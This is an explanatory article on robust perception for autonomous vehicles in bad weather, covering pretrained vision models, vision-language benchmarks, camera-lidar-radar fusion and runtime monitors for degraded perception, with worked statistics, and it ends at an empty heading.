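Adaptation means further training a detector on recordings from the place or weather where it will operate. Labelling those recordings is usually the expensive part. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes how to avoid this expense by using SAM3, a large model that finds and outlines objects in pictures, to label bad-weather recordings in advance. The vehicle runs only YOLOv8, a smaller standard detector, which becomes substantially more accurate in bad weather and poor light after training on those labels.

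The method needs no human annotators, but the smaller detector learns the larger model's mistakes. If SAM3 misses a person in fog, YOLOv8 is trained to treat that part of the image as background. People still have to check a sample of the labels, especially those for the objects that are hardest to see. Someone also has to drive in the new conditions before the detector can learn from them.

### Can collecting data ever finish the job?

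Cummings argued that engineers who gather training examples for each gap will always find another. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-car company May Mobility, made a similar argument to Tech Brew in early 2026, saying that trying to collect every rare case fails because new situations keep appearing. The robotaxi company Motional said that less than 1% of the data its fleet collects is useful.

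Whether the collection can finish depends on how the rare cases are distributed. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation, and each occurs on average once in 100 million miles. After *D* miles, the expected number of kinds that a fleet has never met is

1,000 × e^(−*D*/100,000,000).

Suppose a fleet could meet 1,000 kinds of unusual case, each occurring on average once in 100 million miles. After 100 million miles, it would still not have met about 368 of them. After 500 million, only about 7 would remain, and one of those would turn up about once in 14 million miles. Now suppose there are also 100,000 rarer kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. After 500 million miles, the fleet would have met only 0.5% of these, and the rest would together still turn up about once in a million miles. Collecting more data soon deals with the more common cases but barely reduces the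 danger from the rarer ones.

The calculation assumes that a model must learn each kind of situation separately. If a model that has learned to handle snow can also handle blowing ash, the two count as one kind and the list gets shorter. The dispute is therefore about how far learning carries over from one kind of situation to another, and the 2018 results were discouraging for networks trained on a fairly small set of pictures.

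### The reply from large-scale pretraining

Newer systems often start from a model pretrained on an enormous and varied set of pictures. *DINOv3* (2025) describes one such model, which learns without human labels and is the successor to the DINOv2 model in the shifted-image tests. The researchers kept the model frozen, with its weights unchanged, and trained a small detector on the features it produced. The combination set a new record on ordinary photographs, and its lead was especially large on COCO-O, a test with unusual-looking pictures.

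*The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on driving by using an image generator to change the appearance of 2,304 recorded street scenes while keeping the road, vehicles and people in place. The ten versions of each scene include heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk, dust, digital noise and a toy-world look. Because the correct path stays the same, any drop in a planner's score comes from the change in appearance.

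The study compared three ways of training three planners that turn camera pictures into a path. The original version learned only from ordinary recordings. The second also trained on five of the altered styles. The third used frozen DINOv3 features and had no altered pictures in its driving data. The table gives the relative loss of driving score on the other five styles, which no planner had trained on.

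| Planner | Original | With altered pictures | With frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

The planners with DINOv3 scored about as well as the originals on unaltered scenes, or slightly better, so the added robustness did not make ordinary driving worse. Augmentation also helped with unseen styles, which the noise experiments might not lead one to expect, but it helped less than DINOv3.

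Further training can undo the benefit. With a smaller version of DINOv3, the LTF planner's score fell 2.2% on the unseen styles when the pretrained weights stayed frozen and 7.5% when Wang and colleagues adjusted them for driving. The adjusted version scored slightly higher on a standard test, by 0.4 points, so an engineer who relied on that test alone would have chosen the more brittle model.

These results are good evidence that engineers don't have to gather driving data for every change in appearance. They are weaker evidence that the model can handle conditions it has never seen, because its pretraining images probably included plenty of snow, dusk and blur. Pretraining in effect covers many gaps in the driving data before anyone has identified them.

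DINOv3 does much less for situations that are difficult for other reasons. On a separate set of demanding driving scenes, scored out of 100, it raised LTF's score from 25 to 30 and GTRS-Dense's from 45 to 47. It also cannot restore information that the sensor never recorded. The image generator changed how a pedestrian looked but left them in the picture, whereas dense fog may hide them entirely. *DinoRADE* (2026), which combines DINOv3's camera features with radar, reports that these features improve detection especially in good weather. This would be expected if the camera records little useful information in bad weather, however good the model.

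*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* reports that using a large pretrained model improves results across its 27 corruptions but makes the detector more complex. In a vehicle, the extra computation may delay braking.

### Do vision-language models supply the missing context?

Cummings's deeper objection was that learned perception lacks the expectation and experience that let a driver infer a lane line under snow. Vision-language models learn from text as well as images, so they might supply this knowledge. Two benchmarks test whether they do so when the images are poor.

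*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about 19,200 street pictures. The questions cover what an object is doing, what it will do next, what the car should do, and how the car will steer and change speed. The researchers tested 12 models on these questions with clean pictures, with 15 kinds of corruption, and with entirely black pictures.

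GPT-4o's perception answers scored 35.4 out of 100 on clean pictures and 35.3 on corrupted ones, while people's accuracy fell considerably. The model's stable score is not good evidence of robustness, because it scored 36.5 with no picture. On the multiple-choice perception questions, where guessing would get 33% right, it answered 59.0% correctly with the picture and 59.5% without. People got 93.3% right with clean pictures.

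The model could do this because the questions mention which camera recorded the object and where it appears in the picture, which is often enough to guess whether a car is turning or going straight on. The largest version of Qwen2-VL, however, had been using the picture, since its score fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without it.

The models usually gave a plausible answer instead of stating that they could not see, and they mentioned the damage only if the question described it. When it did, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9 points in fog and 13 in the dark, and models more often replied that the picture did not allow an answer. The benchmark marks this reply as wrong, although it would be safer for a vehicle than a lucky guess.

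*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses real fog, rain, sleet and snow instead of simulated damage. Each of its more than 13,000 test questions comes with a camera image and overhead maps of lidar and radar data. Some questions are directly about whether an object is fully, partly or not at all observable to a given sensor. Others are about the positions of objects, the main source of risk and the safest response.

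| Share of correct answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL 32B | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each sensor can observe | 55% | 42% | 41% | 14% |
| Where objects are and how they may interact | 88% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| Which object or area is risky | 68% | 53% | 60% | 57% |
| Whether a planned path is safe | 72% | 54% | 79% | 42% |
| Choosing a cautious action | 99.8% | 92% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

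The models nearly always chose caution but were much worse at judging what the sensors could observe or where the danger was. The high scores for caution mean little, because a model that always picked the most careful option would probably score as well without looking at the data. Gemini may have had an advantage, since Yan and colleagues used it to refine the questions and labels before people checked them.

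The two commercial models seem to be poor at judging what each sensor can observe in any weather. Gemini answered 56% of the questions on this correctly in normal weather and 57% in fog, while GPT-5 scored 40% in normal weather and 54% in sleet. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that bad weather clearly impairs the models' ability to make these judgments.

Training on such questions helps, but the gains seem mostly limited to questions of the same kind. Yan and colleagues trained a small model on normal weather and then on bad weather. Its score for judging planned paths rose from 52% to 99%, and its score for judging what sensors can observe rose from 44% to 65%. On DriveBench, which uses different recordings and questions, the gains were only 0.1 to 2.4 points.

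A model's confidence is also an unreliable sign of whether it can see clearly. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models of up to 10 billion parameters on pictures with added glare, fog, blur and smudges. On one set of questions, glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42% to 30%. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 50 to 63 points, which is consistent with its confidence staying at about 92%. A method that emphasises the relevant parts of the picture helped some models on some questions and harmed others.

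Cummings described machine learning as having only bottom-up perception. GPT-4o's answers to black pictures suggest the opposite fault, that it relies on expectations without correcting them against the picture. A human driver who infers a lane line under snow also knows that the line is hidden and slows down. Newer models have replaced most of the models in these tests and may do better, but a high score on a driving benchmark is not enough to show it. Running the same benchmark without the pictures would be more informative.

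### What end-to-end driving changes

An end-to-end model maps sensor data directly to a path, so its driving does not depend on choosing one label from a list. It can learn to steer around a sofa without a label for sofas. It also does not have to discard an object's movement history when the label changes, as Uber's software did in Tempe.

End-to-end models need fewer labels, but bad data can still make them fail. The planners that lost 6% to 10% of their score in the tests by Wang and colleagues were end-to-end models. In one scene with added snow, the original LTF planner chose a path that left the road and hit the kerb, although the road had not changed. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that end-to-end models give a vehicle more ability to reason about situations it has never seen. That may be true of some models, but the LTF planner did not show this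 ability in the snow scene.

Failures are also harder to locate in end-to-end models. After the Tempe crash, investigators could list each label the software gave the pedestrian and the path it predicted the pedestrian would take based on that label. An end-to-end model may leave no such record. Yan and colleagues note that scoring the vehicle's final path shows whether it was safe, but not whether a failure began with the sensor data, the positions of objects or the judgement of risk.

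Engineers can recover part of this information. Some end-to-end models, including LTF, also learn to detect objects, and those detections can be logged even if the planner does not rely on them. Wang and colleagues also mapped which parts of the picture most influenced GTRS-Dense. In the original scene, these were concentrated on the vehicle ahead, but when the scene's appearance was altered, they were scattered. Such maps show where the model's processing changed but do not prove that the change caused the bad path. Comparing two versions of a scene that differ in only one respect gives stronger evidence, and investigators could generate such versions from a crashed car's recordings.

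## Combining sensors: what redundancy repairs and what it does not

If fog completely hides a pedestrian from a camera, no amount of training will let a detector find the person in the image, but a radar may still register them. Most driverless cars therefore use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate. Fusion can make up for one sensor's weakness, but bad data from one sensor can also spoil the combined estimate, even when the other sensors are working well.

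### Where the data come together

Engineers can combine raw data, learned features or finished detections.

Software combines raw data by projecting each lidar point into the camera image, so that some pixels have a distance as well as a colour. One network then processes the result and can combine faint evidence, such as a dark shape in the picture and two lidar points in the same place. If the lidar is misaligned, its points land on the wrong pixels, and the software may assign a pedestrian the distance of the wall behind them. If a sensor fails, part of the network's input goes blank, a case that may not have occurred in training.

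Systems that combine features first process each sensor's data with a separate network. Many current designs then place the features on a shared bird's-eye-view map, a grid of the ground seen from above. Lidar measures positions directly, so its features can go into the right cells. To place camera features, the network must estimate how far away each part of the image is. The software then joins the two sets of features cell by cell, and a detector searches the map for objects.

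*Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) points out that such designs assume every sensor is working. The detector has learned to interpret the joined features, so bad values from one sensor can hide good values from another. Late data also put features in the wrong cells. If the camera picture is 0.1 seconds older than the lidar scan, a car crossing at 15 metres per second appears in two places 1.5 metres apart. Software that knows the delay can correct for the vehicle's own movement, but it has to estimate how other objects moved.

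Some designs use attention, in which the network calculates how much weight to give each sensor's features. This lets the network leave out a missing sensor, though Paek and Kong note that the computation can grow with the square of the number of patches the software divides the data into. Attention does not guarantee that a system can still work when a sensor fails. TransFusion, a well-known design, finds objects with lidar first and adds the camera afterwards, so it cannot run without lidar.

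Combining finished detections is the simplest method. Each sensor has its own detector, which produces a list of objects, and software merges the lists. If a sensor fails, the other lists are still usable. But each detector discards weak evidence before the software merges the lists. If the camera and lidar detectors each give a pedestrian a confidence of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, both discard the pedestrian, even though the two detections together are fairly strong evidence. If a sensor is misaligned or its data arrives late, the merged list can also include the same car twice.

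Software that combines sensors needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of objects and raise one false alarm an hour, and their errors are independent. If the car responds to either detector, it misses 0.01% of objects but has two false alarms an hour. If it waits for both to agree, it has almost no false alarms but misses nearly 2% of objects.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for separate channels that could each drive the car alone, such as one that uses cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. Sensors that feed a single channel may cover the same area, but they are not independent, because the channel needs all of them.

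### When sensors miss the same object

Separate channels help only if they fail on different objects. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, set out the mathematics. If each of two detectors misses a share *p* of objects, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 1% and the misses are uncorrelated, both detectors miss 0.01% of objects. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to 0.11%, eleven times as many. A correlation of 0.6 raises it to 0.6%, so the second detector catches only four in ten of the objects that the first one missed.

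Sensors that work separately can still have correlated misses because they operate in the same weather. Suppose 1% of objects appear in heavy snow, where each of two sensors independently misses 32% of them, and each independently misses 0.7% of the rest. Each sensor then misses about 1% of objects overall, and both miss 0.11%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. A safety case that multiplied the two average miss rates would underestimate the joint miss rate by a factor of ten. About 95% of the joint misses happen in the snow.

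Sensors can also fail together for reasons other than weather. Spray from a lorry can coat every sensor on the front of a car. A knock to a roof rack can misalign the camera and the lidar together, and a fault in a common clock can give both the wrong time. The camera detector and the lidar detector may also both fail to recognise an overturned lorry if their training data contains no labelled recordings of one.

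Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of two neural networks correlate, using small pictures of handwritten letters and everyday objects. When the networks were trained on the same pictures, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for objects. Training them on separate pictures lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65, while using a different network design made almost no difference. The networks were simple and were given the same test pictures, so these figures are weak evidence about a camera paired with a radar. The researchers also crudely imitated different sensors by giving networks views of three-dimensional digits from different directions. This reduced the correlation more effectively, but it was still too high to treat the errors as independent.

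Correlation between subsystems' errors also makes it harder to prove that redundancy makes a perception system safe enough. By one paper's most favourable estimate, showing this directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. With two independent subsystems, testing each one separately would take 52 million. A correlation of just 0.01 raises that to 37 billion, and proving that the correlation is low enough to ignore takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

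### Fusion in real fog

An early experiment showed that adding sensors can make detection worse. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues drove a test car 10,000 kilometres in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. It carried ordinary cameras, lidars, a radar and a gated camera, which flashes laser light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. They trained detectors only on clear-weather recordings and tested them in real fog, rain and snow. The table gives average precision for cars in the hardest of three test categories, which includes small and partly hidden cars. Dense fog means visibility below 100 metres.

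| | Clear weather | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 67.8 | 75.0 |
| Lidar alone | 54.6 | 24.6 |
| Radar alone | 8.2 | 13.0 |
| All sensors, raw data joined at the start | 68.6 | 67.1 |
| All sensors, features joined near the end | 69.5 | 63.2 |
| All sensors, features exchanged throughout | 77.8 | 73.9 |
| The same, weighted by information content | 79.5 | 76.7 |

The camera's score was higher in fog than in clear weather, probably because the foggy scenes had simpler traffic, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. In clear weather, every form of fusion beat the camera alone. In dense fog, both simple forms did worse than the camera alone, by 8 and 12 points, because they had learned in clear weather that lidar and camera agree, which was no longer true in fog.

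The most successful version used entropy to estimate how much information each part of each sensor's data contained. Entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of pixels in a small patch that have the value *i*. A patch of uniform grey fog has an entropy near zero, and the network learned to give such patches less weight. This raised its score above the camera's, but only by 1.7 points. Entropy is an imperfect guide to quality, since random noise has high entropy and a clear sky has low entropy.

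### Radar in snow

The radar in that experiment contributed little on its own, partly because it reported at most 100 points and did not measure height. In *K-Radar*, Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022) tested a radar that measures height, and they kept its full signal instead of reducing it to points. They recorded 35,000 frames on South Korean roads, many of them in the country's snowiest province, and trained similar detectors on the radar and lidar data. The table shows average precision for saloon cars, scored by their outlines on the ground.

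| Weather | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.5 | 56.6 |
| Fog | 76.2 | 52.0 |
| Rain | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Light snow | 57.6 | 51.6 |
| Heavy snow | 56.6 | 30.8 |
| Sleet | 60.3 | 23.1 |

Heavy snow cut the lidar detector's score by almost half and the radar detector's by about two points. The lidar's main problem was buildup on the sensor rather than snow in the air. Sleet froze on its window, and after five minutes of driving in heavy snow, a layer of snow covered the front of the camera, the lidar and the radar. This layer blocked the lidar's light but not the radar's radio waves. A condition that affects every sensor therefore need not disable them all, and a heater or wiper might restore much of the lidar's lost score.

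The radar's advantage is narrower than it appears in the table. When the score also counted height, lidar was slightly ahead in normal weather (52.3 against 49.9) and in rain (44.5 against 42.0). A box needed an overlap of only 0.3 to count as correct, and the test covered saloon cars, which return much stronger radar echoes than pedestrians.

The training and test recordings also contained the same kinds of weather, so the results do not show how well the detectors would handle weather absent from the training recordings. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that many tests of lidar and radar fusion have the same overlap.

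In later work on the same recordings, Paek and Kong added the camera. They trained one detector on all seven combinations of camera, lidar and radar, so that it would keep working with whichever sensors remained. The detector divides the map into patches and learns how much weight to give each sensor in each patch. With all three sensors, its average precision for saloon cars was 87.2 at a stricter overlap threshold of 0.5, though only within a strip about 13 metres wide along the road.

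Researchers found that camera features became useless in the worst weather, but *RAF* (2026) argues for keeping the camera because snow can leave an object with few or no lidar and radar points. It trains the network directly to recognise pixels spoiled by snow or rain on the lens. Earlier designs had to learn this indirectly, from their detection errors.

### Losing a whole sensor

A broken cable can cut off a sensor's data completely, whereas bad weather usually only degrades it. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, simulated complete sensor failures on nuScenes for three detectors that combine camera and lidar features on a shared map. With the lidar off, each detector's average precision fell to 0.0. The camera images were intact, and a camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same scenes. The fused detectors depended so heavily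 on lidar that they could not use the images without it.

One remedy is to switch sensors off at random during training, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Zhang and colleagues removed the lidar data from a quarter of the training examples and the camera data from another quarter, and kept both in the rest. They also gave each detector a second camera pathway that never uses lidar data, and a small network that sets the balance between the two pathways. The table shows the results for the detector BEVFusion.

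| Average precision | Original | Random switching-off only | Redesigned, with switching-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors working | 66.9 | 56.1 | 68.3 |
| No lidar | 0.0 | 12.1 | 32.8 |
| No cameras | 56.2 | 44.1 | 63.6 |
| Lidar with a narrowed view | 20.2 | 11.8 | 41.1 |

Switching sensors off during training without changing the design made the detector worse in every condition except a total loss of lidar. This decline is not inevitable. CMT, an attention-based detector trained with sensors switched off in the same proportions, scored 69.7 with both sensors and 37.8 without lidar. Training order also mattered. The redesigned detector first learned to work from cameras alone. When the researchers instead trained all its parts together from the start, it scored only 41.6 with both sensors and 4.8 without lidar.

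A score of 32.8 is about what cameras could achieve alone, so the redesign recovered nearly all the performance possible with the remaining sensor. But it is still less than half the normal score, and a vehicle in that state should not keep operating normally.

The redesign did little when the camera images and lidar data were both degraded. In the heaviest simulated snow, it raised the score from 0.5 to 2.5. A camera-only detector scored 0.0 and a lidar-only detector 1.3, so there was little useful data to combine. Zhang and colleagues also simulated misalignments of up to 5° and delays of up to three frames, and the redesigned detector outscored the original in both tests.

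### Weighting each region by its reliability

A drop of water on a camera lens may blur one corner of the image and leave the rest sharp. Software that can only keep or discard the whole image must either accept the blurred part or lose the sharp part. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this decision region by region.

During training, their software adds a fault, such as mud on the lens or a missing wedge of lidar points, and records how badly it damaged each region on a scale *M* from 0 to 1. The network learns to raise its estimate of uncertainty *V* to match:

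*V*(damaged) = *V*(clean) × e^(*αM*).

When *α* is 3, one of the values used, a destroyed region should get about 20 times its normal uncertainty. The system then multiplies each region's features by e^(−*ηV*), where *η* is a learned positive number, so uncertain regions count for less. Another weight adjusts the overall balance between the two sensors but never cuts either off completely.

The test covered 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

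| Damaged sensor | That sensor alone | Both, with equal weights | TransFuser (attention only) | Both, weighted by region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 18.4 | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 16.8 | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | – | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

With equal weights, adding an undamaged lidar to a damaged camera did not help. The score was slightly lower than with the damaged camera alone, though the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Weighting by region scored best throughout. However, the faults were simulated and mostly of kinds the system had trained on, and Tao and colleagues did not test other fusion methods designed for damaged sensors. The uncertainty estimate rose 37-fold when the camera signal disappeared but only 1.1-fold when the colours shifted, so it missed the colour shift almost entirely.

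Good fusion can hide a fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* points out that fusion methods can compensate for a failing sensor without identifying the sensor or the fault. A car might then drive normally on its last working sensor, with no warning that the others have failed.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. The company argues that extra sensors add ambiguity, because when radar and camera readings conflict, the software must decide which is right, and a wrong choice can cause a crash or a needless emergency stop. It also argues that cameras are sufficient if the network learns from enough driving, since people drive mainly by sight. Cameras are cheap, so a carmaker can put them on millions of cars and collect that data.

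The opposing case is that different types of sensors fail under different conditions, as *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) notes, and Waymo's choice of sensors reflects this. Eight cameras facing the same low sun do not provide this redundancy because the glare can impair them all at once.

The experiments give Tesla's argument about ambiguity some support. In dense fog, simple fusion did worse than a camera alone, and with equal weights a clean lidar did not help a damaged camera. But better designs tested in the same experiments removed most or all of the penalty, which suggests that the problem was how the software combined the data. Removing the radar also ends the disagreement between sensors without correcting any error in the camera, and the car loses a sign that the error exists.

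It is harder to judge from published work whether enough data can make cameras sufficient. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the camera-only detector DETR3D scored 34.3 on clean data and 2.0 in the deepest simulated darkness, while BEVFusion, which also uses lidar, scored 62.1 in the same darkness. But DETR3D is an old research model trained on a small public dataset, and Tesla's networks are trained on far more driving data. In fog, by contrast, the camera was by far the best single sensor in the northern European tests.

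Comparing sensors one at a time does not show how much a second sensor would help, because a sensor that is poor on its own can still be valuable alongside another. Suppose a camera misses 1% of the objects that matter and a radar misses 20%. If the misses are independent, only 0.2% of objects escape both. If the radar misses everything the camera misses, it adds only false alarms. The value of an additional sensor depends on how often it detects, in time to brake, objects that the cameras missed, and on how much false braking it causes. None of the experiments above measured this on the road.

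Comparing Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates is a poor way to measure the effect of their different sensors, because the cars also differ in software, maps, roads and speeds, and a human supervises Tesla's driver-assistance system. A federal investigation of how that system behaves in poor visibility may reveal failures, but it cannot show whether a radar would have prevented them.

The most convincing test would compare a camera-only system with a fused one, using recordings from a single fleet fitted with every sensor. Engineers would train both systems on the same recordings, with equal effort, and replay the same dangerous moments to each, sorted by weather and light. They would then need to check the results in real driving, because a car that brakes earlier changes what happens next. Companies whose vehicles carry mixed sensors already have recordings suitable for the training and replay,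 but camera-only fleets cannot supply them because they have no record of what lidar or radar would have detected.

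## Detecting degraded perception and responding to it

A vehicle can slow down in fog that its sensors cannot penetrate only if its software detects that perception has degraded. In testing, engineers find errors by comparing detections with human labels. These labels are not available on the road, so a runtime monitor, which checks the perception system during driving, has to rely on indirect signs. The hardest failure to recognise is the confident error, in which the detector gives a wrong label a high score or reports an empty road without indicating uncertainty.

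### Confidence scores

The cheapest sign is the confidence score that detectors already produce. It is informative only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the detector is right. In a calibrated detector, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains, about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort detections into bins by score and calculate the expected calibration error:

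ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |*a*ₘ − *c*ₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of detections in bin *m*, *N* is the total, *a*ₘ is the share that are correct and *c*ₘ is their average score. If a detector gave every detection a score of 0.9 and 70% were correct, the error would be 0.2.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* reports this error for five detectors trained only on clear daytime images. The smallest, YOLOv8n, had an error of 0.016 in clear daylight and 0.014 at night, although its average precision more than halved. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. Engineers therefore cannot assume that one detector's scores are as trustworthy as another's.

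YOLOv8n's well-calibrated confidence scores would not make it safe at night, because calibration error covers only the detections a detector makes, not the people it misses. YOLOv8n found only 25% of the people in the night pictures, compared with 45% in the daytime ones. The two sets came from different collections, so darkness may not explain the whole drop. When it did report a person, it was right 73% of the time at night and 69% in daylight.

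Engineers can correct a detector's confidence scores after training. One common method, temperature scaling, divides each raw score by a constant *T* before converting it to a confidence. With *T* = 2, a raw score of 4 gives a confidence of 0.88 instead of 0.98. The correction makes the detector less overconfident but does not help it find objects it missed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a test on foggy street scenes in which a different correction improved calibration, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

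Choosing *T* also requires labelled examples from the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. A value chosen in sunshine may be wrong in fog, and a confidence threshold chosen in sunshine does not guarantee any particular miss rate there. The same problem affects position estimates. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tests their calibration in simulated fog, snow and altered brightness. A planner needs an error estimate with each position, because "12 metres away" could be accurate to 20 centimetres or to 2 metres.

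### Disagreement among models

Comparing several models can reveal an error that a single model's score would not show. Engineers train several networks for the same task, run them on the same data and measure how much their outputs differ. If three networks give a shape at the kerb pedestrian scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the disagreement is a reason for caution. A less demanding version runs one network several times with random parts switched off, as in the field-of-view experiments described earlier, but both versions add computation.

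Neither version helps when all the networks make the same mistake. Gottschalk and colleagues found correlations of about 0.7 between the errors of simple networks trained on the same pictures. If two detectors' misses were that strongly correlated, comparing them would reveal only about three in ten of the pedestrians the first missed.

### Unfamiliar input and predicted failure

Another kind of monitor checks whether incoming data resemble the training data. One method stores the features that a network computed for its training images and measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest stored ones. A large distance suggests that the new image is unlike those the network was trained on.

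But unfamiliarity is an imperfect guide to danger. A detector may easily find a car with an odd paint job and miss a pedestrian on an ordinary street at dusk. To measure how much this matters, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, used monitors to reject pictures in which the detector YOLOv8 was likely to miss someone, then counted the people YOLOv8 found in the remaining pictures.

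With no monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in a standard set of everyday photographs. Three established tests for unfamiliar input, each set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, raised this to only 65.1–65.5%. The researchers' own monitor raised it to 84.5%. It learned from examples of YOLOv8's successes and failures, and it compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a predecessor of the DINOv3 model described above. A mismatch between the two suggests YOLOv8 has missed someone.

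The advantage was smaller on pictures of rain, snow and fog. YOLOv8 detected 71.4% of the people in the pictures that the new monitor accepted, compared with 67.3% to 68.3% for the three older tests, so it still missed nearly three in ten people even with the best monitor. Rejecting a picture is also easier in an experiment than on the road, where the vehicle is still moving and has to respond.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a similar idea for lidar in *TRIM*. Their monitor takes a summary of the internal activity of CenterPoint, a lidar detector, over four frames covering 1.5 seconds. It estimates whether CenterPoint is missing a road user in a strip 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. CenterPoint missed at least one road user in this strip in about 15% of the test frames.

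The researchers scored each monitor by how often it rated a random bad frame as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 0.5. Their own monitor scored 0.70. A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score scored 0.44, worse than guessing. They think this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so at least one is likely to get a high confidence score.

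A monitor that scores 0.70 is still far from a usable alarm. To catch 95% of the bad frames, it had to raise false alarms on 76% of the good ones. It would then sound in 79% of all frames, and only 18% of its alarms would be real, hardly better than the 15% expected from picking frames at random. Catching only half of the bad frames reduces false alarms to 24% of the good ones. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

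### Comparing sensors and checking the lens

If lidar shows something solid in the lane and the camera detector reports nothing, one of them is wrong or has a poorer view. Comparing the two can catch a confident error in one sensor, but not an object that both miss.

A disagreement between sensors also does not show which one is at fault. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) proposes predicting what the perception system would output under each possible fault, and using the vehicle's movements to tell the faults apart. Suppose a camera and a lidar disagree by 1° about the direction of a post, and the car drives straight towards the post. The correctly aligned sensor shows the post straight ahead throughout, while the misaligned one shows it 1.7 metres to one side at a distance of 100 metres and 0.35 metres to that side at 20 metres.

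The most direct way to detect degraded perception is to check the image for damage. Software can count saturated pixels to detect glare and measure sharpness to detect water on the lens. A patch that stays the same while the rest of the scene moves past is probably dirt.

Checks for degraded images work best when much of the picture is affected. A car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall at a distance of 50 metres covers about 0.04% of an 8-megapixel picture with a 120° view. Glare that saturates 0.1% of the pixels could hide the car completely and leave the rest of the picture clear. A check sensitive enough to react to such a small patch would also react to street lamps, chrome and wet tarmac.

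### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms, because degraded perception is rare. Suppose one minute in 1,000 is degraded, and the monitor catches 95% of degraded minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones. In 1,000 hours of driving, 60 of the 60,000 minutes are degraded, and the monitor catches 57 of them. It also raises about 599 false alarms in the 59,940 normal minutes, so only 57 of its 656 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

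In general, the share of alarms that are real is

*sd* / (*sd* + *f*(1 − *d*)),

where *s* is the share of degraded minutes the monitor catches, *f* is the share of normal minutes with a false alarm and *d* is the share of all minutes that are degraded. The table keeps *s* at 95%.

| Degraded minutes | Real alarms if *f* is 1% | Real alarms if *f* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% |
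| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |

A monitor's warning of degraded perception is much more believable on a foggy morning than on a clear afternoon. Software can therefore require less evidence of degradation when the forecast, the time of day or reports from other vehicles indicate that poor visibility is likely.

Someone who drives an hour a day would get a false alarm from the 1% monitor roughly every 1.7 days and a real one every two or three weeks. After a month, many people would stop paying attention to the alarms. Waiting for a second alarm a minute later before responding would help less than it seems, because the causes of false alarms, like those of missed detections, often persist. The car would also travel 1.2 kilometres during that minute at 20 metres per second.

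An alarm that is probably false can still justify a response that does little harm. If 9% of alarms are real, responding is worthwhile when ignoring a real alarm would do more than about ten times as much harm as responding to a false one. Easing off the accelerator would usually meet that test, but an emergency stop on a motorway might not.

False alarms have caused harm in practice. NHTSA opened an investigation of 695,000 Teslas in 2022 because they were braking unexpectedly. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard and a drop in reports. There were 300 reports when the case opened, 19 in 2025, and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates to fix the problem. Such updates can reduce false braking by improving perception or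 simply by making the car less likely to react.

### Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

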